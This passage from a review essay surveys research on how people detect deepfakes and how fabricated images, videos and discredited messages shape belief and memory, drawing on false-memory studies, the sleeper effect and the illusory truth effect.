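With the warning, 21.6% picked only the deepfake, and 45% picked more than one clip. The low success rate partly reflects the difficulty of judging all five clips correctly. As Lewis and colleagues point out, a viewer who judges single clips with 65% accuracy would get five in a row right only 12% of the time. Among participants who chose exactly one clip, 39% chose the deepfake, about twice the rate expected from random picking. So the warning prompted people to use a weak ability to tell real clips from fake ones, though it may also have made them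 more willing to call any clip fake. The experiment used one deepfake of one actor, so it does not show how the result would vary with other material.

### The cues people use, and how sure they feel

*The Psychology of Deception* (Plohl, Smrke and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire built from interviews and tested on 733 people in three languages. The answers fell into two groups, one about presentation (mouth movements, blurring, gestures and the sound of the voice) and one about content (whether the message was plausible and whether a reputable source had posted it). People who trusted the media more found the content of deepfakes more trustworthy, but trust in the media was unrelated to how they rated the presentation.

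Viewers of the ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 portraits most often cited a painting-like look and the image's texture as cues. Ivory and colleagues tested whether relying on such cues was related to accuracy. Their participants relied most on image quality, which had no significant relation to accuracy, but greater reliance on skin smoothness was associated with better scores. For voices, people who relied on inflection were more inclined to call a voice real but were no more accurate. Those who listened for breathing did slightly better, even though Lavan and colleagues had edited the breaths out of the recordings. Because eight cues were tested for each kind of material, the link between breathing and accuracy may be a coincidence.

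People may not be able to name what makes a face look real or fake to them. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites evidence that viewers detect deepfakes by taking in the face as a whole, since they do worse when it is upside down or partly covered.

Confidence predicts accuracy in some tasks but not others. Ivory and colleagues scored how well each person's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The average was 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices, so people were very slightly more confident in their wrong answers about voices than in their right ones. People who were confident about faces were nearly always confident about voices too, but skill at one barely predicted skill at the other. This suggests that confidence in these tasks reflects temperament more than evidence. Confidence did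 partly predict accuracy for portraits, with a correlation of .38 among 1,667 people. In the group that Lewis and colleagues warned, it had no detectable relation to finding the deepfake.

Overconfidence may also affect what spreads. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), which used videos from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, found that people who overrated their ability to judge the videos were more willing to share them. This is a correlation, and people who like sharing videos may just feel surer about them.

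### What visible faults do to a message

A fault in a video can affect viewers even if they never decide that the video is fake. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with an educational video in which an unknown actor explains viruses to the camera. They collected the data in 2023 and used the synthesis tools of that time.

In the first experiment, 333 Americans saw the opening two minutes of the video either untouched or with a ghostly duplicate laid over the picture. The duplicate lowered credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale. The second experiment, with 355 people, used the full video and compared a fainter duplicate, an echo on the voice and a one-second delay in the sound. None of these made the video significantly less credible than the untouched version, though it was rated less credible with the duplicate or the delay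 than with the echo.

In the third, 365 people saw the original, a version with a synthetic face, one with a synthetic voice, or one with both. Only the combination significantly reduced credibility, from 6.18 to 5.64. Of the people who saw it, 54% thought someone had digitally altered the video, compared with 14% of those who saw the original.

People trusted the fully synthetic video less than the original, even though they found the synthetic versions just as easy to follow. Wegmann and colleagues had expected faults to reduce trust by making a video harder to follow. The second and third experiments also tested people's knowledge before and after the video, and the version they watched did not affect how much they learned. All the facts were in the soundtrack, which stayed intelligible. These results show that a viewer can doubt the presenter and still learn the material. Because the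 script was accurate, the experiments did not test whether people absorb falsehoods equally well.

The loss of credibility was modest, and 5.64 is still well above the middle of the scale. In the first experiment, a ghosted picture of a real person was enough to cause the loss without any AI. Genuine footage that is blurred or badly recorded, as film of a disaster often is, may lose credibility in the same way.

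### When the faults are gone

If viewers rely on visible faults and the faults disappear, they have to judge by context and expectation instead. Lewis and colleagues set out the logic with Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability, before anyone watches a clip, that it is fake. When a viewer judges it to be fake, the probability that this is correct is:

P(fake | judged fake) = (1 − F)p / [(1 − F)p + (1 − H)(1 − p)]

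For the hypothetical viewer with a d′ of 0.59 and a lean towards "real", the result is 67% if half of all clips are fake, but about 10% if one in twenty is. If she cannot tell real clips from fake ones at all, H equals F and the expression reduces to p, so watching a clip gives her no information about where it came from.

Expectations largely determine viewers' judgments well before that point. Suppose a viewer expects three genuine clips for every fake and sets his criterion to get as many right as possible. With a d′ of 2, about what people managed with the ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 portraits, he would call 94% of genuine clips and 33% of fakes real. With a d′ of 0.59, he would call 98% of genuine clips and 94% of fakes real. If he instead expected three fakes for every genuine clip, then at that lower d′ he would reject 94% of the genuine ones. He would be reasoning correctly in each case,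 but from a clip that gives him too little evidence to overturn his expectation.

In their voice experiments, Lavan and colleagues found that listeners' judgments of real voices depended on which other voices they heard. Listeners called the same human recordings human 81% of the time when the other voices were generic AI ones, which are fairly easy to spot, but only 62% of the time when the others were voice clones.

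The actual proportion of fakes may matter less than what people believe about it. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024), Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues showed participants speeches of which either 20% or 80% were fabricated. The proportion had no significant effect on how well participants told real speeches from fabricated ones. Participants weren't told the proportion and got no feedback, so they had little chance to learn how common the fabrications were.

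Another of their experiments gives an idea of what judging by plausibility alone would be like. They presented real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump in several forms, and 501 participants scored as follows:

| Form of the speech | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% |
| Silent video | 64% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% |
| Audio | 81% |
| Video with sound | 86% |

These people relied more on how the politicians spoke than on what they said. When the researchers replaced voice actors with text-to-speech in the 2023 versions, detection of the deepfakes fell from 83% to 72%. If a deepfake had no faults in face or voice, viewers would have little more to go on than people who read only the transcript. The 41,313 visitors who took the same test online judged transcripts with 43% accuracy, which is worse than guessing.

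Plohl and colleagues similarly found that about a third of viewers detected deepfakes that were well made and matched the speaker's known views, while 44% to 60% detected crude ones that contradicted those views. Because the deepfakes differed in both quality and plausibility, we can't tell how much of the difference in detection was due to plausibility.

Context can improve a viewer's judgment if it is informative. The hypothetical viewer might also consider who posted the clip. If this clue alone would give her a d′ of 1, and it is independent of the picture, her combined d′ is √(0.59² + 1²), or about 1.16. With equal numbers of real and fake clips and no bias toward answering "real" or "fake", she could get 72% right, compared with 62% from the picture alone and 69% from the poster alone.

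Some evidence suggests that people can judge whether a video is real by reasoning about its content. Subtitles raised accuracy on silent video by five percentage points, perhaps because viewers could compare the words with what they knew of the speaker, though subtitles also make it easier to check whether the lip movements match. Among the students Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested, those who reasoned more analytically were slightly better at judging videos but no better at judging isolated faces, which offer much less to reason about.

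The evidence on whether knowing the source helps viewers is less encouraging. Groh and colleagues cite research in which Americans were generally good at telling reliable publishers from unreliable ones. But they also cite experiments in which making the source more prominent did not help people identify fabricated stories or manipulated images, and had mixed results for headlines. Those experiments did not test video without visible faults, where the publisher's name would be one of the few clues left.

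## How fabricated pictures and videos become false memories

People treat vivid detail as a sign of real experience, and the clip of the laughing politician is full of it. The source monitoring framework therefore predicts that some viewers who think the clip is genuine will come to remember the laugh as something they followed in the news at the time. It also seems to predict that a fabricated clip will produce more false memories than a written version of the same story, which has no sights or sounds. Experiments have confirmed that fabricated pictures produce false memories, but they have mostly failed to show that pictures do so more effectively than text.

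### From the clip to "I remember that"

What people learn after an event can change how they remember it, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. *Face/Off* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic demonstration. People watched a recording of a car accident and then answered a question about speed. Those whose question used the word "smashed" instead of "hit" gave higher estimates and were more likely to report broken glass, though there was none.

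A photograph can lead people to remember a news event that never happened. *Photographs cause false memories for the news* (Strange, Garry and colleagues, 2011) explains why. When people try to remember an event, they use what they know to picture it, and if the images come easily, they conclude that they are remembering. A photograph makes the event easier to picture by supplying some of those images.

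Suppose the viewer watches the politician's clip on Monday, and on Friday a colleague mentions the hospital closure. She immediately recalls the grin and the voice, and the whole affair feels familiar. She only faintly remembers where she saw the clip, and her colleague doesn't ask, so she says she remembers it.

### Doctored photographs, and photographs that prove nothing

Long before deepfakes, psychologists tested whether edited photographs could create false memories. Wade, Garry and Read (2002), in *A picture is worth a thousand lies*, inserted childhood pictures of 20 people into a photograph of a hot-air balloon ride. According to their families, none of them had ever taken such a ride. Over three interviews, which included exercises in picturing the scene, half came to report complete or partial memories of the ride.

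Doctored photographs can also change how people remember public events. In *Changing History* (2007), Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus showed Italian participants original or doctored photographs of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest and a 2003 protest in Rome. People who saw the doctored Rome picture remembered more physical confrontation, damage and injuries, and were less inclined to join future protests. UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007) reports that the study had 299 participants.

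Later results were weaker. Nash, in *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, had an artist add placards and riot police to a picture of the 2012 Olympic torch relay. Among 203 British residents, the doctored picture changed answers to three of nine questions: how many spectators were protesters, how smoothly the relay went, and how well the police controlled the crowd. It did not detectably change estimates of arrests, injuries or damage. Two more experiments, on the 2011 royal wedding, also found small effects on some answers, and the effects were similar when the picture was an obvious fake.

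Strange and colleagues used only genuine photographs, none of which showed the event in the headline. They told 98 students in New Zealand that they would see 40 real headlines from the past three years, but two were false, including one about Tony Blair under fire for a botched rescue attempt in Baghdad. Each headline stayed on the screen for four seconds, either alone or with related photographs, such as Blair speaking in Parliament. The students then had eight seconds to answer "remember" if they recalled the specific occasion on which they had learned of the event, "know" if they knew of it without recalling how, or "neither".

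With photographs, students claimed to remember 45% of the main set of true headlines, compared with 27% without. Photographs also made them more likely to "remember" the false events, by a little over half a standard deviation. "Know" answers did not rise significantly for either kind of headline. But this doesn't mean that the photographs left familiarity unchanged, because a student who answers "remember" cannot also answer "know". Strange and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the share of "know" answers (K) by the share of headlines that were still available for one:

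F = K / (1 − R)

Here R is the share of "remember" answers and F is the estimate of familiarity. For the true headlines, F calculated from the group averages was .24/.55, or about .44, with photographs and .27/.73, or about .37, without. Calculated student by student, F was .42 with photographs and .35 without. Familiarity was significantly higher with photographs for the false headlines as well.

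Photographs made students more likely to say they remembered both true and false headlines, so they may have lowered how much evidence students needed before saying "remember". There were too few false memories to check this with signal detection theory. Strange and colleagues point out that some of the extra "memories" of true events may also have been false, since a student can falsely remember hearing about something that did happen.

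These results help explain how a picture can raise belief without proving anything. A head-and-shoulders photograph of a politician makes it easier to picture him laughing at a hospital closure, though it is no evidence that he did. People can mistake that ease for a sign that the claim is true. Nash cites experiments in which people more often accepted trivia claims when a related but uninformative photograph appeared beside them. A doctored photograph has this effect and also looks like proof. Nash also describes earlier work in which the apparent credibility of doctored videos explained most, but not all, of their influence on belief.

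### Believing it, remembering it and having seen it

"False memory" covers several mistakes, and studies that count different ones will report different rates. Someone who is wrongly sure that a politician laughed, but cannot recall the moment, has a false belief, while someone who also seems to re-experience it has a false recollection.

False beliefs are much easier to produce than false recollections. *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails* (Dolan, 2026) reports on an experiment in which researchers told 103 adults that they had experienced a childhood event they had earlier denied, either losing a toy or nearly drowning. When the researchers told people they had lost a toy just once, up to 52% believed it. Before the researchers asked people to imagine the event, only 9% to 16% reported a false recollection, depending on the group. The experiment used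 no pictures, and each group had at most 30 people.

A person can also remember seeing a clip without remembering the event it shows. Everyone who watched a deepfake of a man laughing can truthfully say, "I saw a video of him laughing." A viewer makes an error when she places that experience at another time or place, for example by saying that she saw him laugh on the evening news. *False memories of fabricated political events* (Frenda, Knowles and colleagues, 2013) came closest to separating these answers. In 2010, 5,269 readers of the online magazine *Slate* viewed three real political events and one of five invented ones, each with a photograph and a caption. Half of the readers said they remembered the invented event. Of all readers, 27% said they remembered seeing it at the time, and nearly as many said they remembered only that it had happened.

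Many of the "memories" included feelings. According to one caption, the vice-presidential candidate John Edwards brought up the sexuality of Dick Cheney's daughter during a debate, when in fact the moderator had raised it. An Edwards supporter recalled, "I cringed a little when he brought it up." The photograph was unaltered and showed Cheney looking angrily at Edwards. With its false caption, it misled 65% of the people who saw it, a higher share than three of the four doctored pictures did.

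People more easily remembered events that suited their politics. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to remember George W. Bush on holiday with a baseball star during Hurricane Katrina, and conservatives were more likely to remember seeing Barack Obama shake hands with the president of Iran. Source guessing predicts this pattern when a story feels familiar and the reader has to decide where it came from.

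Many readers did not hold these memories very firmly. When told that one of the four events was false, 53% of those who had "remembered" the invented event picked it out, and the other 47% picked a real event. About 73% of those who had not "remembered" it picked it out, and 25% would have done so by chance. Every reader saw a photograph, so the experiment cannot show how many would have "remembered" the event from the caption alone.

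### AI edits to pictures people have already seen

Generative AI makes it easy to alter a picture that somebody has already seen, and to turn a still picture into a video. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, tested both with 200 people in the United States. Participants spent two minutes looking at 24 photographs, including holiday, news and archive pictures, and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Each of four groups of 50 then saw a different second set. The first group saw the same photographs again. The second saw five-second AI videos made from them. The third saw the photographs after AI had edited 12 of them, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. The fourth saw videos made from that edited set.

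All the participants then answered questions about the original photographs, with the crucial part of each picture masked. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and the researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory. The averages for the 12 pictures that AI edited for the last two groups were:

| Second set of pictures | False memories out of 12 | Correct memories out of 12 | Confidence in false memories (1 to 7) |
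|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited images | 2.27 | 7.94 | 4.54 |
| Videos of unedited images | 2.84 | 6.98 | 4.38 |
| Edited images | 3.77 | 6.47 | 5.03 |
| Videos of edited images | 4.64 | 5.26 | 5.41 |

The first row shows how often people were wrong when nothing had misled them. Edited images added about 1.5 false memories to that baseline, and videos of edited images added about 2.4. Both increases were statistically significant. Animating an unedited photograph did not significantly increase false memories, so the false content mattered more than the movement.

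It is less clear whether turning an edited image into a video makes it more misleading. False memories did not differ significantly between people who saw the edited stills and people who saw the edited videos. But the video group had significantly fewer correct memories and was significantly more confident in its false ones. An AI video also adds made-up events before and after the moment in the image, which gives the viewer more false material to remember.

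Edits to people caused the most errors. Participants who saw the edited videos answered 45% of questions about altered people wrongly, compared with 19% in the group that saw unedited photographs. Distrust of the media and of institutions did not significantly protect participants.

These are source errors. The participants had seen both versions a few minutes apart and remembered the altered detail, but they attributed it to the wrong set. In the eyewitness experiment with the misleading text, asking people where each item came from removed the effect of the false details. Here, people still mixed up the two sets, even though the questions asked about the originals and the second set was labeled "AI-enhanced image". Two nearly identical pictures may be harder to tell apart in memory than a picture and a text.

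Most people who see a deepfake of a politician have no original to confuse it with. Guo, Zhong and Hu (*People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, 2025) studied a situation closer to this, though they measured belief in headlines, not memory of events. They made 20 photograph-like images with Midjourney, wrote a false headline to match each one, and added 20 real pictures with true headlines, avoiding politics and health. Their 212 American participants rated how realistic each image was and how much evidence it gave for its headline, and later rated their belief in the headline, all on scales from 0 to 10.

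Belief in the false headlines was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of realism and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of evidence. Belief did not vary with how surprising the image was. These are correlations, since nobody randomly paired the same false headline with a good and a bad image. A scene may look realistic partly because such things do happen, which would also make the headline easier to believe.

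Telling people that the headlines were false reduced their average belief in them from 4.14 to 2.13. Realistic and persuasive images did not make the correction less effective, and a week later they were unrelated to how well people remembered it. So a convincing fake seems to have an advantage only until it is corrected. However, the corrections and the memory test showed only the headlines, and Guo and colleagues did not test what happens when someone sees the image again.

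Looking closely at the images may have made people believe the false headlines slightly less. A separate group of 150 people, who rated their belief without judging the images first, believed the false headlines slightly more (4.41) and the true ones about as much.

### Video against text

*Synthetic Human Memories* compared altered pictures with unaltered ones. It had no group that read about the changes instead, so it shows that AI-edited pictures mislead people but not whether written descriptions would have misled them as much. A research group at University College Cork has compared fabricated media with written descriptions several times.

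In *Deepfake false memories*, the first attempt to test whether deepfakes cause false memories, Murphy and Flynn gave 682 people fake news stories as text, as text with a photograph, or as text with a deepfake video. Participants found the deepfakes convincing, and some reported false memories, but video did not reliably produce more of them than the other formats. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Strange and colleagues that adding photographs to headlines shown for four seconds increased false memories. One possible reason for the difference is that a full story, unlike a bare headline, gives readers enough detail to picture the event.

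Murphy and colleagues next told 436 people about six film remakes. Two were invented, including a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. Three of the descriptions came with a clip, which was a deepfake if the remake was invented. On average, 49% of people "remembered" an invented remake, and the clips made no significant difference.

This was a lenient test of recollection, because the researchers counted "I've never seen this film, but I've heard of it" as a memory. A person can give that answer from a sense of familiarity alone, which a sentence of text can supply. The measure also did not separate real films from invented ones very well. People remembered the real remake of *Total Recall* 49% of the time with a clip and 43% without, which was similar to the results for three of the four invented films. When the researchers later told people that some remakes might be fake, clips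 made them more confident that the real films were real, but not that the invented ones were.

For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), Murphy and other colleagues asked a first-year student to make political deepfakes quickly with tools anyone can find online. They tested them on 443 people in Ireland, using invented scandals about two politicians. The deepfakes planted false memories and in some cases cut people's stated willingness to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but their effects were not consistently stronger than those of text.

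In the detailed figures, video had a stronger effect than that summary suggests. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6% of people falsely remembered the scandal after reading about it, compared with 14% after a deepfake audio recording or video and 25% after a better video made with a paid service. The effects on voting were less consistent. They appeared for Simon Harris but not for the other politician, Mary Lou McDonald, and the audio recording hurt Harris more than the paid-for video did.

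The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories* describes a larger experiment by the Cork group, in which more than 2,000 people saw invented stories of politicians saying something damaging about housing. This time, people "remembered" the story about equally often whether they saw it as text or video. Text lowered willingness to vote for the politician by 13%, compared with 4% for video.

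| Invented story | Reported by | False memories with a deepfake | False memories with text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Captain Marvel* remake | Murphy and colleagues | 75% | 70% |
| *Indiana Jones* remake | Murphy and colleagues | 42% | 44% |
| *The Matrix* remake | Murphy and colleagues | 39% | 45% |
| *The Shining* remake | Murphy and colleagues | 40% | 39% |
| Irish political scandals (443 people) | Hedrih | 14%, or 25% for the paid-for video | 6% |
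| Irish politicians on housing (over 2,000 people) | The Journal | 23% | 22% |

Text may be as effective as video at creating false memories. Murphy and colleagues suggest that readers have to imagine the scene and may later mistake what they imagined for a memory, whereas a video shows viewers the scene. They cite a follow-up to the balloon study in which 80% of people formed a false memory after reading a misleading text, compared with 50% of those who saw a doctored photograph. On this account the framework still holds, but the prediction that vivid pictures should be more effective than words was too simple, because it left out the detail that people imagine when they read.

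Studies of belief have had similar results. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) made deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor for *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, and found them about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio.

In the scoping review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) searched for peer-reviewed studies up to April 2024 and found only 22. Two measured memory, both of them the Cork group's experiments on news stories and films. Six compared deepfakes with another format. Of the four that measured credibility, two found that people believed deepfakes more than text, and two found no advantage. Ching and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support claims that deepfakes are uniquely powerful. The evidence is also too thin to rule those claims out. Gillian Murphy took part in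 the review and in all of the Cork memory experiments, so replications by other groups would carry extra weight.

The quality of the deepfakes is another reason for caution. Viewers rated the film clips between 50 and 72 out of 100 for how convincing they were, and there is some evidence in Hedrih's figures that better videos plant more false memories. In *Synthetic Realities*, how often viewers caught a fake depended on how it was generated and on its subject (historical footage, film and media, or nature). A result from one deepfake made in 2022 may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of another made with current tools.

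### Repeated exposure outside the laboratory

People see a successful fake more than once. They might see the politician's laugh in a friend's post, then in a parody, then in a news item about the controversy. But in most of these experiments, people saw the fabrication once or twice and answered questions within minutes. None of the 22 studies in the review tested anyone after a delay, so they could not have detected an effect that grows as people forget where a clip came from.

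Some evidence suggests that repetition would make a fake more believable. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, found that people judged images they had already seen to be more credible than new ones, whether the images were genuine or AI-generated. This finding concerns belief in the picture, and a person might believe a picture is real without later claiming to remember the event.

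Repeated attempts to remember a fabricated event could also contribute to false memories. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* describes an experiment in which 51 students discussed an invented childhood mishap, such as spilling a punch bowl on a bride's parents. Nobody remembered it at the first interview, but 17.6% did by the second and 25.4% by the third. The interviewers pressed for full details. A social media feed does not do this, but friends arguing about what the politician did might press each other in a similar way.

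Repetition might also work against a fake, since each new encounter is another chance to see a correction or notice a flaw. The net effect probably depends on whether corrections reach as many people as the clip does, which these experiments do not measure.

Long-term evidence is scarce partly because researchers who plant a false political memory are ethically required to tell participants the truth before they leave. The Cork group did so, then followed up 300 people and found no lasting effect on beliefs or memories. This suggests that the debriefing worked, but it cannot show what people would have remembered without it.

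A more informative experiment could invent a harmless event and give people either a video or a written account of it, once or several times over a few weeks. A third group would see neither, to show how many people claim to remember an event they have never come across. After a month, the researchers would ask everyone three separate questions: whether the event happened, whether they can recall it, and where they learned of it. They should also run a second analysis that includes inattentive participants, because on a phone such people would still have scrolled past the clip and perhaps read the caption. In the film study, 570 people completed the survey, and Murphy and colleagues excluded the 111 who admitted that they had not watched the videos.

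## What happens to belief once the source is forgotten

Someone who sees the laughing politician on a parody account will probably dismiss the clip at the time. The source monitoring framework predicts that this disbelief can fade. If the viewer forgets the account sooner than the laugh, the clip will eventually come to mind without the reason for rejecting it. The viewer would then believe it more, despite having learned nothing new. Psychologists have tested this prediction since the 1940s, mostly with written arguments.

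### The sleeper effect

During the Second World War, Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield measured how an army propaganda film affected American soldiers' opinions. The gap between soldiers who had seen the film and soldiers who hadn't was wider after nine weeks than after five days. The researchers called this the sleeper effect. They suggested that soldiers had distrusted the film at first, but later remembered its argument and forgot where it came from.

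In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested this by having Yale students read four short articles on current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publisher, and the same text carried a trusted name for some students and a distrusted name for others. The submarine article was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which only 1% rated trustworthy.

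The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately after, and four weeks later. Sixty-one attended all three sessions, which gave 244 readings to analyse. Each figure below is the percentage of readings after which opinion moved towards the article's position, minus the percentage after which it moved away.

| Named source | Straight after reading | Change over the next four weeks | Total after four weeks |
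|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 23.0 | −10.7 | 12.3 |
| Distrusted | 6.6 | +7.4 | 14.0 |

Articles attributed to trusted sources were more persuasive at first, but this advantage had disappeared a month later. Students learned the content about equally well whether or not they trusted the source. They answered 84% of factual questions correctly when they trusted it and 82% when they didn't. After four weeks, they answered about two-thirds correctly in both cases.

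Forgetting the source does not fully explain the result. After four weeks, students who had originally disagreed with an article from a distrusted source could still name that source 55% of the time. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that the content no longer reminded students of its source. A student might still answer "*Pravda*" when asked who wrote the submarine article, but would no longer think of *Pravda* when asked about submarines. Herbert Kelman and Hovland found support for this idea in 1953. When they reminded people of the source before a delayed test, the trusted source's advantage returned.

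Everyone in the Yale experiment read the articles, so Hovland and Weiss could not tell whether opinions on these subjects were changing anyway.

### A true rise, or only slower decay

A trusted and a distrusted message can end up equally persuasive in two ways. In an absolute sleeper effect, support for the distrusted message grows over time, by more than opinion shifts among people who never saw it. In a relative sleeper effect, the trusted message loses support faster than the distrusted one. Only an absolute effect means that people come to believe what they had discounted.

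Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 sets of data to find out which occurs. They measured change in standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between different opinion scales:

| What people received | Change in agreement over time |
|---|---|
| Message with a reason to trust it | −0.21 |
| Message with no information about its source | −0.11 |
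| Message with a reason to distrust it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

On average, the sleeper effect is relative, because agreement with discredited messages rose by the same amount as agreement among people who received no message. Even at first, though, people who received a discredited message agreed with it 0.19 standard deviations more than people who received none, and the difference was about 0.30 later.

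Agreement also rose by about 0.25 under some conditions, though this is not visible in the average. People had to learn the reason for distrust after the message, and they had to be able and motivated to think about what they read, for example because they had seen it more than once or because the issue affected them. When the reason for distrust came first, agreement did not reliably rise, however much people knew or cared about the subject.

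Both the message and the discrediting information also have to be strong. A weak message won't persuade anyone later. If the discrediting information is weak, people believe the message immediately and their agreement then declines.

One explanation for why timing matters is that people who don't yet distrust a source take its arguments seriously and form an opinion from them. Discrediting the source later suppresses that opinion without undoing the thinking behind it. After 17 experiments, Anthony Pratkanis, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues added that what people learn first tends to last longer, so the discrediting information fades sooner than the message. People warned in advance can resist the message from the start. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) cites an earlier review of 12 studies in which such warnings made messages less persuasive.

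The direct evidence on memory is limited but points the same way. In the 11 data sets that recorded how many people remembered the discrediting information, the sleeper effect was larger when fewer people remembered it. Two experiments also found that people remembered the arguments better than the source after a delay, and that the sleeper effect grew with that difference.

Vividly imagining a message's content may also help persuasion rise after the message is discredited. David Mazursky and Yaacov Schul showed people an advertisement for a car and then discredited it. Persuasion later rose by 0.59 standard deviations among people instructed to imagine driving the car and write down their thoughts about the arguments. It did not rise among people who received no such instructions.

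A fact-check of the politician's clip could easily meet these conditions. People who care about the hospital might see the fact-check hours after they first saw the clip, when they have already watched it twice more. A notice on the clip's first frame would not meet the conditions. But this reasoning applies findings mostly about text to video. Three-quarters of the data sets used written messages and only 8% used film or slides. Most participants were students, and the typical group that received discrediting information had 27 people.

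The type of discrediting information may also matter. Agreement rose by 0.22 after notes saying that a message was false, but by only 0.02 when the source was untrustworthy. But the notes always came after the message, so part of this difference is due to timing.

### Familiarity mistaken for truth

Repetition can make even a claim with no supporting arguments more believable. People rate statements they have encountered before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. Another is that repetition strengthens the links between the ideas in a statement, making it seem more coherent.

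Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs of publication bias, they estimated the effect of repetition on belief at 0.37 standard deviations. The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for trivia and similar statements (0.41). *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* shows that prior conviction does not necessarily protect people from this effect.

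Remembering the source works against familiarity. Ian Begg, Ann Anas and Suzanne Farinacci showed this in 1992 with obscure statements, an experiment that Mitchell, Dodson and Schacter (2005) describe in *fMRI Evidence for the Role of Recollection in Suppressing Misattribution Errors*. They told participants that some statements were true and others false. If participants remembered this, they could answer accordingly. If they didn't, familiarity would make both kinds of statement seem true. With R as the probability of recollecting the source and F as the probability of calling a statement true from familiarity alone:

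P("true" when told it was true) = R + (1 − R)F

P("true" when told it was false) = (1 − R)F

Participants rated the false statements as truer than new ones unless the sources were especially memorable. Making the source harder to recollect lowered the estimate of recollection (R) but left the estimate of familiarity (F) unchanged.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could raise belief. Suppose people call 50% of new claims true, and F is .70. If R is .50, meaning they remember half the time that a claim came from a liar, they will call it true 35% of the time, less often than a new claim. If R falls to .10 over the next month, the figure rises to 63%. But familiarity also fades. If F drops to .55 over the same month, people will call the claim true about 50% of the time, which is more than 35% but only about as often as a new claim. Memory of the label therefore has to fade faster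 than familiarity for a known falsehood to be believed more often than a new claim.

Experiments in which people learn that a claim is false fit this account, though their results vary a good deal. In *Reading is believing*, students judged repeated statements more valid whether or not the source was reliable, and whether they learned this before or after reading. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, however, information that a statement was false reversed this effect on average, so people rated repeated falsehoods as less true than new statements. The reversal was largest when researchers told people later that the statement was false (−1.12), and smaller when the statement came from an unreliable source (−0.73). Simple "false" labels had no reliable effect (0.04).

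Each of these estimates rests on between 5 and 16 results, so the ranking could change. They also measure how well a correction works when researchers test it, not how long it lasts. Only 41 of the 366 results in the whole analysis came from tests more than a week after people first saw the statements. The sleeper effect also requires a correction that works very well at first.

The illusory truth effect also depends on what people do when they first encounter a claim. It was 0.47 among people who simply read or heard the statements, but 0.10 among those who had to judge their truth at the time. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports the same pattern with advertising. But this protection seems to fade after about two days, and people scrolling through a feed are more like those who simply read the statements.

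Grinfeld and colleagues found that both genuine and AI-generated images also benefit from repetition. For statements, Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of repeating the exact words and repeating the meaning in other words. Generative AI can produce such variations cheaply, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* raises the concern that a campaign could use them to make a claim familiar without looking coordinated.

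### What people learn from stories

Fiction is a much older example of content that people know is made up. In *Making Television Reality* (1991), Michael Shapiro and Annie Lang used reality monitoring to explain how television drama shapes people's ideas about the world. Viewers know that a murder in a police series is fictional, but when they later estimate how common murder is, they may recall the scene without remembering that it was fiction.

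Harris, Cady and Barlett (2007), in *Cognition and Media*, give the example of a teenager in rural Nebraska who has never been to New York and builds her idea of the city from entertainment as well as news. They expect media to have the most influence where people have the least experience of their own. Most voters never meet the politicians they see on screen, so synthetic clips of politicians fall into this category. But the teenager could do this without confusing drama with news, because she may reasonably assume that a series filmed in New York gets the streets right.

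Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger (2003) had people read short stories containing false statements about the world and then take a general knowledge test. Readers gave some of the errors as answers. They often knew that the answer had been in the story, but reading it there also made them more likely to think they had already known it. Marsh and Lisa Fazio found in 2006 that warning readers about errors did not reduce how many they repeated. Readers repeated fewer, though still some, when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error.

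In a 2007 study, Markus Appel and Tobias Richter had 81 participants read either a story that included false claims about real topics or an unrelated story. The false claims influenced belief more in people tested two weeks later than in people tested immediately. This increase appears to be real, since the study compared the two groups of readers.

Fiction differs from an exposed fake. Novelists invent characters but usually get capital cities right, so readers have some reason to trust background facts. A viewer who learns that the politician never laughed has no similar reason to keep believing the fake. A closer parallel to fiction is an AI-made drama about a real hospital, from which viewers might pick up invented details about waiting times or closures.

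### Forgetting what AI contributed

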